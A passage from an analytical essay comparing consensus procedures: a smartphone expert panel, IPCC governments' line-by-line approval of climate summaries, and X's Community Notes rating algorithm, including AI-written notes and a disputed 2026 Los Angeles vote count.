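In another case, the original claim was that most American parents would like to *delay* the age at which their children get smartphones, but the conclusion describes uncertainty about whether most parents are *concerned* about that age. A parent could be concerned and still buy the phone, so the conclusion does not quite answer the original question.

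### How much the caution cost

Van Bavel told Thompson that the organisers wanted more than 90% agreement on every claim and often had to adapt the wording "to make a bigger umbrella". One would expect a drafter who needs nearly everyone's approval to weaken the wording. But the experts were also reviewing the evidence, and some of the original claims went beyond it.

If studies show only that girls who use social media more tend to be more perfectionist, the panel was right to drop "increases". But the conclusion's wording, "may be associated", leaves even the correlation in doubt, although researchers can establish a correlation without knowing its cause.

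With the words "even the direction", the statement on social deprivation allows that heavy use might leave some teenagers *less* isolated. Otherwise it looks like a platitude. Haidt and his chief researcher, Zach Rausch, point out in After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones* that nearly everyone could easily agree with it, because almost anything worth studying in social science varies with people's personal and social circumstances.

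The original claim was not very strong either. One reader commented on After Babel that "can" makes a claim easy to accept, since chocolate can cause an allergic reaction but rarely does. If the direction of the effect varies, heavy use isolates some teenagers, which is enough to make the original claim true. Neither version specifies how many teenagers are affected, or how badly.

The conclusion about a minimum age is different because it is a clear statement about research. A minister who reads only that conclusion learns that good evidence is missing, but not what most of the experts would guess. Their guess is in the full text, where each statement opens with the results of Survey 1.

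The printed criticisms also preserve some of the disagreement, which a list of approved statements would have left out. The review concluded that the evidence on phone-free schools is too limited and inconsistent. One expert wrote that the case against phones during the school day was much more compelling than the review suggested, while another cited a study and wrote that no research supported the policy.

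### The National Academies' verdict

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had already studied social media and adolescent health with a more conventional committee. Eleven experts wrote narrative reviews of the harms and benefits, and ten reviewers gave feedback but were not asked to rate the conclusions. Mansfield and colleagues (2025) quote the report's finding that existing studies do not justify concluding that social media is changing the health of the adolescent population as a whole.

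That cautious verdict answers a specific question that the smartphone panel never voted on. The 26 claims cover steps in Haidt's argument, such as falling mental health and lost sleep, but not whether phones or social media *caused* the national decline. The two results are compatible, since heavy use could disturb some teenagers' sleep without the research showing a change in the health of teenagers as a whole.

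A parent deciding whether to allow a phone in the bedroom would learn more from the panel's statement on sleep than from the Academies' sentence, which is more informative about whether social media explains the rise in teenage depression. Overall, the panel's 26 conclusions contain more detail, especially about which links have the least evidence. But the comparison can't show that voting claim by claim produced the extra detail, because the two groups also differed in size, membership and method, and the Academies' full report contains much more than its verdict.

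The Academies also considered benefits, whereas the panel's organisers chose to examine only potential harms. This is a clear case of skewed selection before anyone voted. Even if every approved statement is accurate, a list drawn from those 26 claims could not show that social media helps some teenagers find friends or support. The organisers acknowledge this limit. They also left out Haidt's claims about boys, including those on video games and pornography, to keep the surveys short.

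Survey 1 allows a closer comparison because experts first gave an overall verdict. Of 150 experts, 66.7% said that the overall impact of smartphones and social media on adolescents depended on context, 26% called it negative and 4% called it positive. On the separate claims, a majority chose "probably true" for 23 of the 26. Largely the same people thus gave much more definite answers to the specific questions, as the hypothesis predicts. Part of the difference is due to the answer options, however, because only the overall question included "context-dependent" as a choice. Capraro and colleagues concede that both formats may have distorted the results.

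The overall conclusion is still disputed. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, argues that the harm is widespread enough to affect adolescents as a population, which is the opposite of the Academies' finding. The next chapter, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), notes that professional science organisations have reached different conclusions.

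### Two readings of the same results

Haidt and Rausch helped to write both the 26 claims and the paper. In After Babel, Haidt's newsletter, they compare the final statements to proof beyond reasonable doubt. They argue that legislators should use the lower standard of civil trials, the preponderance of the evidence, and that Survey 1 meets it. More experts chose "probably true" than "probably false" for every claim, and for 21 claims the ratio was at least five to one.

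This is a fair description of what the panel believed, but it relies on opinions the experts gave before the group reviewed the evidence. The article also misdescribes one of the final results. It reports a consensus that heavy use can cause sleep deprivation and that chronic sleep deprivation can harm mental health, which together would link phones to mental illness. But the final text leaves it unclear whether heavy use can cause sleep deprivation, and agreement on "some sleep problems" is not enough to establish the link.

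Supporters of regulation also welcomed the study. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, presented it as a firmer basis for new rules than pressure from voting parents. However, the panel had found insufficient evidence on all three proposed policies.

When asked whether "all these academics say smartphones harm youth", Capraro replied that this was inaccurate and that there was causal evidence only for sleep problems. The psychologist Ruben Arslan quoted the reply in a comment on After Babel.

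Some of the paper's other authors objected to its framing. Freethink's *How consensus can undermine science*, written by a researcher who answered the surveys and then withdrew, quotes four of them. Rachel Kowert said the focus on "proving" Haidt's claims made the process "flawed from the start", although she thought Capraro had earnestly tried to address people's concerns. Pamela Rutledge said Haidt had urged the team to state consensus more clearly in the abstract than she thought the data justified. She attributed the loss of qualifications partly to this pressure and partly to a journal's word limit. Mark Coulson called the project "extremely inclusive" and said the team had addressed all his comments. The writer knew all four and does not present them as a representative sample.

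### Who joined and who stayed away

The organisers left the definition of "expert" to the people who nominated panel members, some of whom simply searched Google Scholar for relevant papers. Freethink reported that the recruitment emails named Haidt and Jean Twenge, who has also written a book about the dangers of phones, and that some researchers did not take part because they did not trust the team to be objective. The organisers personally invited several prominent sceptics, including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, but none of them is listed as an author.

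Capraro and colleagues reply that Haidt and Rausch took no part in analysing the data or writing the first draft, and that Capraro had no previous connection with either of them. They also say that some sceptics may have answered anonymously. They found some evidence that critical experts were more likely to drop out, but argue that the final texts still reflect those experts' comments. This reply is only partly convincing, because critics who dropped out did not vote on the final texts, even if their arguments were kept.

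Some sceptics left the panel, and After Babel reports that several well-known experts withdrew too, because they found the statements too weak. Haidt and Rausch think sceptics had disproportionate influence over the wording, since a few objections were enough to force a more cautious revision.

Sceptics who did not take part probably matter more for Survey 1, on which Haidt and Rausch rely, than for the final statements. A sceptic would have little reason to reject a statement that the evidence is insufficient, but could have changed how many respondents believed each claim. If 110 people answered the question on social deprivation, about 73 thought the claim was probably true and 19 probably false. Another 54 sceptics would have produced a tie. That is a large number, but about 150 of the 288 people who received the survey rated no claims.

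### The studies that nobody could find

Survey 1 also asked what kinds of evidence existed for each claim. For several causal claims, many experts chose "replicated causal evidence from field studies", meaning that more than one study had tested cause and effect in real-world settings. Arslan objected in his comment on After Babel that the review team could find no such studies for many of these claims. He questioned whether the organisers had recruited the right experts, and argued that Haidt and Rausch should not rely on Survey 1.

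The paper partly accepts this objection, advising readers to treat some of the Survey 1 answers as opinions because they were not entirely grounded in evidence. The objection weakens the beliefs more than the final statements, because the team wrote the statements after looking at the studies the experts had suggested.

The review could also miss existing evidence. The final text on behavioural addiction said no expert had provided experimental evidence, but two comments in Survey 4 pointed to a randomised experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. Gentzkow and Song were also among the paper's authors. The rules allowed no more changes by then, so the team printed the correction beside the conclusion. The statement had the lowest approval of the 26, but 92.2% of those who rated it still accepted a text that two colleagues had identified as factually wrong.

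### From "consensus statement" to "collective review"

The newest version is retitled *A collective review on some potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use*. Its abstract no longer gives approval rates of 92–97%. It reports that "a large majority agree" on the decline in mental health, on sleep problems and on several correlations, and that the panel found insufficient evidence for most of the other claims.

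The new title is more accurate, because "consensus statement" could suggest that the experts had agreed on whether phones harm teenagers. But the new abstract is less specific in places. The original said the evidence was limited or preliminary on social deprivation, relational aggression, age restrictions and school phone bans, while the new one groups these under "most other claims". A legislator who reads only the abstract would no longer learn that the panel had examined school phone bans and found too little evidence to judge them.

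## Governments approve a climate summary line by line

The smartphone panel published one statement that nearly 8% of its raters had rejected, but in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a smaller share of governments can block a sentence. The IPCC, which two UN bodies founded in 1988, assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Its three working groups cover the science of climate change, its effects, and ways of limiting emissions. Each group's report is too long for most officials to read, so its authors also write a Summary for Policymakers, and governments must agree on every line.

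### Who decides what a sentence says

In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes this "approval" of the summary from the weaker "acceptance" of the full report. When governments accept a report, they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they do not negotiate its wording.

The working group's co-chairs draft the summary, governments and experts comment on it in writing, and the authors revise it. Delegates and authors then meet, usually for a week. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes what happens to each sentence:

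1. The chair opens the sentence for discussion. If nobody asks to speak, it passes.
2. If delegates object, the authors explain the sentence or suggest new wording.
3. If a few are still dissatisfied, they talk with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. A larger dispute goes to a "contact group", led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.
4. If that fails too, governments can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

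Authors have less formal power than people often suppose. The IPCC (2013) requires in its procedures that the summary be consistent with the full report, but states only that the lead authors "should be consulted" about this. De Pryck writes that, in practice, governments could not change a statement against the authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to resign. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice later in 2014, the authors said they would resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

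The consistency rule is better at keeping false sentences out of the summary than at keeping true ones in. An author can point out that a new wording contradicts chapter 5, but leaving out one of the chapter's findings doesn't contradict the chapter.

Governments do not have to delete what they cannot agree on. Under the IPCC's governing principles (2013), when consensus is impossible, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded", with scientific differences appearing in the document itself. Skea (2025), the Panel's chair, presented this as the current rule. But according to De Pryck, delegates dislike being named in the summary and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes, where few people will see them.

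### Berlin, April 2014

The best-known deletions come from the session on limiting emissions, where delegates from 107 governments had six days to approve a draft of nearly 40 pages. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) gives a detailed account.

The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, compared a leaked draft with the approved text and described two of the missing graphs. One showed emissions from upper-middle-income countries rising steeply between 2000 and 2010 and almost catching up with those of high-income countries. The other showed median emissions per person of 13 tonnes a year in high-income countries and 1.4 tonnes in low-income ones.

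The authors told delegates that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. They had chosen four groups to make countries as similar as possible within each group and as different as possible between groups. The think tank's sources said Saudi Arabia led the opposition, with support from countries including India, Egypt and Venezuela. Opponents argued that the World Bank's categories had nothing to do with climate, that sorting countries by income in a single year biased the results, and that income did not "capture history". Some wanted to divide countries into developed and developing instead. The authors replied that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

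A contact group spent three days on the problem. Supporters offered a footnote explaining that the categories had no meaning outside the report, and the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a note on methods. Opponents rejected both. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, proposed deleting the figures and asked the group for text everyone could accept, but the group could not agree on whether to write "developed countries" and "developing countries". The authors thought phrases like "some other countries" would add nothing, so they proposed deleting the related text as well rather than weakening it.

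Some delegates then asked that the summary at least cite the chapters containing the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and the plenary removed two chapter references.

The material stayed in the full report. The IPCC's *Introductory Chapter* (2014), one of the two chapters concerned, carries a notice that governments accepted it but did not approve it in detail. Readers who searched the full report could still find the emissions of each income group, but the summary no longer directed them there.

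### Why governments blocked accurate figures

The recorded objections were mainly to grouping countries by income, not to the emissions data. The 1992 UN climate convention had divided the world into industrialised countries, which were expected to act first, and everyone else. By 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, which was to apply to all countries. Readers might have concluded from a graph with four income groups that Saudi Arabia, a high-income country, and China, an upper-middle-income one, should take on more of the cost. Opponents feared that the graphs would shift attention away from what rich countries had emitted over many decades. Delegates judged the factual statements by the prescriptive ones that other negotiators might base on them.

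The deletions also removed facts that would have helped poorer countries, including the graph of emissions per person and a comparison of emissions counted where goods are made with emissions counted where people use them. The second method assigns the pollution from a Chinese factory's exports to the countries that buy them. Shreekant Gupta, an economist who coordinated a chapter of the report, complained that the approved summary dwelt on rising emissions in the developing world and did not mention how unequal emissions per person were. The selection was skewed, and some of the countries that stood to lose from it had asked for the deletions.

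The IPCC's (2014) record of the session lists 13 delegations with reservations about the income groups, or about one in eight of the governments present. Others not on that list, such as China, opposed keeping the chapter references. Because the plenary never voted, nobody can tell whether developed and developing countries agreed on the figures. Several developing countries, including Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico, expressed concern about the decision to delete the figures.

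### What survived the same week

Other disputes in Berlin ended differently. The table paraphrases draft and approved wording from the Bulletin's account.

| Draft | Approved summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010. | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010. | Kept, with a longer period and a wider category |
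| More than half of the CO₂ emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years. | About half came in the last 40 years. | Weakened slightly |
| Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of the growth from 2000 to 2010. | Energy supply caused 47%, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3%. | Made more specific |
| Keeping greenhouse gases to about 450 parts per million would involve cutting emissions by 40–70% by 2050. | The same range, with figures for less ambitious scenarios. | Kept and extended |
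| Ten countries produced about 70% of CO₂ from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. | – | Deleted before the session and not restored |

Saudi Arabia had asked for the longer period in the first row because it expected fossil fuels to account for a smaller share over four decades. The share hardly changed, although the wider category makes the two numbers hard to compare. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, had also warned delegates that suppressing the finding would be a "dereliction" of the Panel's responsibility.

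Delegates even settled a dispute over the phrase "global commons problem", which some feared would have legal consequences. The approved text instead explains that greenhouse gases mix globally, so each country's emissions affect all the others. A footnote gives the technical term and adds that it has no particular implications for law or for how countries share the effort. A similar disclaimer failed for the income groups, where every way of grouping countries favoured someone in the negotiations, but the description of a shared problem did not single out any country.

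### Comparing drafts with approved texts

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments received with the approved versions of all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014. Every summary got longer, by between 17% and 53%, but a summary can gain thousands of words and still lose some of its most useful information. The Berlin summary, an unusual case, lost three figures and ten panels of figures but still grew by 27%, because delegates and authors added about three words for every one they removed.

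Politically sensitive passages often grew too. The passage on cumulative emissions in the 2013 summary on climate science grew from 145 words to 275. It contained the "carbon budget", the finding that warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO₂ ever emitted, which implies a limited total for the world to share. *Changing climate change* reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed mentioning cumulative emissions and that delegates reportedly approved this part last. By contrast, the Berlin section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

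Only half of the summaries became easier to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Most became more cohesive, meaning that the text linked its ideas more explicitly.

For the 2014 summary on the effects of climate change, Mach and colleagues classified all 886 edits by purpose. The summary's writers had made about two-thirds of them before the approval session, mostly for clarity and scientific rigour. Edits during the session more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. Only 6% of the purposes assigned to these later edits were changes in how strongly a claim was qualified, which suggests that delegates did not spend most of their time adding caveats. But the count doesn't show whether those changes made claims more or less cautious, or how much each edit mattered. Chris Field, who co-wrote the study, had also co-chaired the working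 group whose edits it classified. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

Such comparisons also miss anything the authors left out of the first draft. De Pryck reports that authors check whether a statement will cross a government's "red line", which can lead to self-censorship.

*Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation* (Hai, 2021), a preliminary paper, analysed governments' attempts to change these texts. Governments' preferences about scientific statements matched their positions on climate policy. For example, large polluters favoured statements about the cost of cutting emissions. The IPCC was more likely to change a statement to satisfy opposing governments when the science was uncertain. Strong evidence may therefore protect a finding from being weakened, although the income figures were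 deleted in Berlin despite strong evidence.

### Later sessions

Governments were still arguing over wording in March 2023, when delegates from 195 countries approved the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* draws on the Bulletin's record and concludes that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the summary's message.

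By late 2025 governments could not agree on when the next reports should appear. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), some wanted them in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and others wanted more time to study the drafts before approving them. Each camp argued that its own timetable would better include developing countries. As with "fair regulation" in the vTaiwan consultation, agreement on a general value did not help them choose between the timetables.

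### Is the veto worth its cost?

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the Berlin report. David Victor, one of the authors, told National Geographic (2014) that bodies requiring consensus "are very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and that he saw no way to fix this. He suggested that the public look more to national assessments. Edenhofer was less critical of the result. Carbon Brief quotes his article as saying that the authors' involvement kept the approved summary consistent with the science. Both views can be right, because a summary can remain consistent with the science even after material is deleted from it.

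Navroz Dubash and two colleagues defended government involvement. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Political implications of data presentation*, they argued that shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy, and that approving it gives governments a sense of ownership that ordinary technical reports do not. De Pryck adds that people generally expect governments not to dispute an approved finding in later UN negotiations.

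Governments sometimes approve a summary without accepting all of its findings. After approving a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". It later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN decision to "welcome" the report. IPCC approval of a sentence means only that no government objected strongly enough to block it, so a government may approve a sentence it does not believe.

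Even so, the Berlin summary is much more specific than a verdict such as "all countries should do their part". It shows which sectors drove the growth in emissions and how far emissions would have to fall by 2050, and a minister can cite those numbers to governments that dislike them. The largest loss was avoidable. The Panel's rules allowed the summary to include the emissions figures with a note that some governments rejected the grouping, much as the smartphone researchers printed their critics' comments beside the conclusions.

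## Community Notes: when opposed groups must agree on a fact check

On the social network X, a bloc of volunteers can keep a correction off a post, much as a few governments can keep a sentence out of an IPCC summary. The volunteers, called contributors, write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X, a note appears under the post "if enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful. The company, then called Twitter, began the project in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

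### How the software measures support from both sides

At first X displayed any note that a large enough share of raters found helpful, so one political side could push a note through if enough of its members turned up. In February 2022 X switched to a model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater intercept is higher for lenient raters. The rater factor represents a person's viewpoint. The software infers it only from past ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar numbers. In *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared this factor with the politicians users follow and found that it closely matches the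 left–right divide in the United States. The note factor shows which side tends to like the note. When rater and note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note intercept is the appeal that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

The software chooses numbers that bring its predictions close to the real ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors. If viewpoint can account for a note's support, the software therefore attributes most of that support to viewpoint.

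In the invented example below, the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and their factors are +0.8 on one side and −0.8 on the other. Under the basic rule, X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Note (invented example) | Helpful, first side | Helpful, second side | Helpful overall | Note intercept | Size of note factor | Displayed? |
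|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 100 of 100 | No ratings | 100% | 0.19 | 0.76 | No |

Note A has more support overall than note B only because more people from the first side rated it. For both notes, the two sides' average ratings are 0.9 and 0.1. Their midpoint is 0.5, which is 0.3 above the overall mean, and the note factor accounts for the gap between the sides. Everyone who rated note C liked it. An intercept of 0.8 would fit these ratings perfectly, but so would an intercept of 0 and a factor of 1. The software picks the combination of intercept and factor with the smallest penalty, which gives an intercept of only 0.19.

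The basic rule does not guarantee cross-group agreement. With the same numbers, a note that 95% of one side and 35% of the other found helpful would have an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0.38, so it would pass. X adds other filters, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes one that blocks notes whose support comes mainly from one side.

The change of rule may also have affected how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared several months of ratings before and after the change. Contributors split less cleanly into two camps afterwards, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes better marks on average, but with only 160 notes the difference could easily be due to chance. A smaller share of notes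 received a decision under the new rule. Other things changed at X in the same months, so the comparison can't show that the rule was the cause.

### What the raters are approving

Users rate each note as a whole. Most notes contain one or more factual statements, a source, and an implied verdict that the post misleads people. Suppose someone complains in a post that Congress has not raised the minimum wage in twenty years, and another user writes a note saying that it last rose in 2009. A supporter of a higher minimum wage could accept the date but consider the note a quibble. They could then honestly rate the note "not helpful", and that rating would count against a true statement.

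The reasons that raters tick suggest that they often rate a note unfavourably for something other than a factual error. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) collected the reasons for unfavourable ratings of 1,332 notes written by people and 1,614 written by an AI program they had built. Only about 23% of those ratings called the note incorrect, for human and AI notes alike. About 44% said that it missed key points. Raters said that the note was not needed in 26% of unfavourable ratings of human notes and 42% of those of AI notes.

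The notes that pass are usually specific. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (*The trust-consensus paradox*, 2025) reviewed the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings and judged that more than three-quarters addressed the post's claim and gave important context. Notes can also be highly accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026), who work on the system for X, cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Contributors mostly vote on finished notes instead of negotiating the wording, so the process tends to delete whole notes and does little of the weakening that the smartphone panel's statements went through.

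### Scams, elections and wars

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.33 million notes and their 213 million ratings from data X released in June 2026. X had displayed 10.85% of the notes, but the rate varied greatly by topic.

| Topic | Share of notes displayed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
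| Guns | 11.3% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

They assigned topics by keyword, which worked for only a fifth of the notes. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in earlier American data, with rates of 39% for scams and 6% for presidential candidates and parties. They conclude that the system "fails by design" on the most polarising content.

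A low rate is not necessarily a loss, because people may write more bad notes about elections than about scams. Finding out requires checking the hidden notes, as de la Fuente and colleagues did for the 25 notes on the 2024 American elections with the most votes. They judged 11 accurate and necessary, but X had displayed only two. The sample is small and the judgments are their own, but the result suggests that the rule hides good notes as well as bad ones.

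Missing ratings explain part of this. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of being shown, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's software on simulated ratings in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). When every simulated rater judged every note, the software hid 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were spread as thinly and unevenly as they are on X, it hid more than 40% in every scenario, even though all the raters were honest.

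X does not display some notes even though left and right rate them similarly. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second factor for each rater and note to the model, it predicted ratings noticeably better, while a third factor added almost nothing. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Notes on vaccines and Ukraine were the furthest from neutral on the second factor. This supports Stray and colleagues' suspicion that many disputes of fact are really about which sources to trust. It also resembles the objection to Polis that a single division between participants misses other ways in which they disagree.

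The topic rates also imply that users see many corrections of scams and few of political falsehoods, so they may assume that an uncorrected political post has passed some kind of check. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

### 24,000 ballots in Los Angeles

Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. During the count the next night, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass. A minute later it added the votes for another group, which included Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Somebody took a screenshot between the two updates, and posts on X claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 ballots. Pratt received 21,870 votes over the two updates, compared with 12,850 for Bass.

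Renée DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) describes the case. By 10 June, contributors had written 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, but X had displayed none of them. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, and eight argued that it was true.

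Nearly all of these notes had enough ratings but were deadlocked, according to NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University that separates deadlocked notes from notes that few people have rated. The evidence also came from more than one side, since the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles reviewed the county's records and announced that every candidate had received votes in every update.

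The claim about the ballots is close to an ideal atomic statement because it makes one assertion that anyone could check against a public record. According to the hypothesis, opponents should have been able to agree on it while still arguing about whether the election was fair. They did not agree, as one would expect if a group can veto a disputed fact as easily as a disputed verdict.

But the raters were voting on whole notes, not just the factual claim. Some may have accepted the vote count but objected to a note that made a wider suspicion look foolish. DiResta does not report their reasons. X publishes the reasons raters tick, so a researcher could count how many called the accurate notes incorrect and how many called them unnecessary.

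### Disbelief or loyalty?

A rater may mark an accurate note unhelpful because they don't believe it, because they want to show loyalty to their side, or because they want to protect a post that helps their side.

Experiments that pay people for correct answers try to separate belief from loyalty. The studies described earlier disagree about how sincere partisan answers are. Their results also do not transfer easily to X, because a rating can keep a correction hidden from other people, whereas a survey answer does not affect what they read. Someone who would give the right answer for a dollar could still have a reason to rate a correction unhelpful.

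Bertani and colleagues explain that new contributors on X earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. This encourages them to predict what others will accept, which is the same as judging accuracy only when the others are accurate. A more direct test would be to pay contributors for agreeing with the official record and see whether notes like those in Los Angeles then passed.

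A more hopeful result comes from 2021 work by Allen and colleagues, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. However, the researchers averaged each group's judgments, and an average can be right while one side is mostly wrong. If a note is accurate, and 90% of one side but 20% of the other say so, the balanced average is 55%, a narrow majority for the right answer. If those votes were helpfulness ratings in the invented model above, the note would have an intercept of 0.35 and stay hidden. People on X also choose which notes to rate, so those with the strongest feelings may be the most likely to take part.

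Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later disappeared. After a note appeared, contributors who usually agreed with its author rated it more favourably, while those who usually disagreed rated it more negatively. These opponents' ratings seem to have caused many of the disappearances. Loyalty may explain the shift, but displaying a note also brings it to opponents who had never seen it, some of whom may sincerely think it wrong.

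In some cases the motive is clearer. The owner of a Telegram channel asked more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts as unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status about a day later, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*. De la Fuente and colleagues counted 24 such appeals in 2024 by one commentator, Jackson Hinkle, and half of the posts in question no longer have visible notes. People who rate a note on request may not have weighed its evidence. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

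Nobody has shown that anyone organised the ratings in Los Angeles. DiResta attributes the deadlock to distrust. She argues that people who have heard for a decade that every referee is corrupt will take agreement among sources as a sign of a deeper plot. Their disbelief would then be sincere, and payment would do little to change it.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025 X has let developers run AI programs that write notes, while people still do all the rating. R Street Institute reports that in the first seven months X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The difference was larger for political notes, with 15.8% of the AI notes displayed and 5.7% of the human ones. But the programs could write only about posts that users had already flagged, whereas people could write about any post, so the programs may have had easier posts to check.

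Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by using ratings of AI and human notes on the same posts. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100. Right-leaning raters, whose approval a note on a right-wing rumour would most need, scored them only about 1 point higher. The advantage was also smaller among people with extreme views on either side.

These notes were longer than the human notes and cited more sources, and raters were no more likely to complain of missing points, so they do not appear to have won approval by saying less. Raters also praised their sources more often and called the notes biased less often. The program's main weakness was that it tended to correct jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims. It worked from prompts and was not trained on ratings, so the result does not show what such training would do.

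*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a proposal that Li and Bakker wrote with members of X's team and others, describes how that training could work and calls it "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback". Software would simulate how different contributors might rate a draft, calculate the note intercept that those ratings would produce, and give the writing model that number as its reward. The proposal also suggests rewarding novel styles and framings, which might stop the model from settling on one safe formula.

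X now runs a system based on a similar idea. Miller and colleagues describe its Community Writer, which uses a version of the company's Grok model with extra training on data about which notes people found helpful. The process has several stages:

1. A first model estimates whether a post is likely to end up with a displayed note, and the system skips many posts that are not.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and write drafts.
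3. Other models reject weak drafts. One of them has been through training to predict whether contributors will find a note helpful.
4. After submission, the system watches the ratings and deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. The total number of notes X displayed each day, including those written by people and by AI, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

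The first and last stages save volunteers' time, but they could skew the selection of topics further. A developer who measures success by the number of notes displayed has no reason to work on a claim that raters will deadlock on. An accurate note about an election could disappear after a few hostile ratings, before other raters had seen it. Miller and colleagues measure how many notes contributors approve. They do not measure how many notes are accurate or how many contested falsehoods go uncorrected, so we cannot tell from their figures whether this happens. AI programs wrote 13 of the accurate notes in Los Angeles, but better writing was not enough there.

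In February 2026, X also introduced "collaborative notes", in which Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revision generally made the notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. But collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. Too few people rated them, and they mostly concerned posts that had attracted no other notes.

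The Los Angeles case shows why the challenges matter. The tool's first note on the original viral post confirmed that results had shown a batch with no additional votes for Pratt. That was true of the screenshot, but it supported a false claim about the count. Neither this note nor the later, accurate versions appeared.

### Changing the rule

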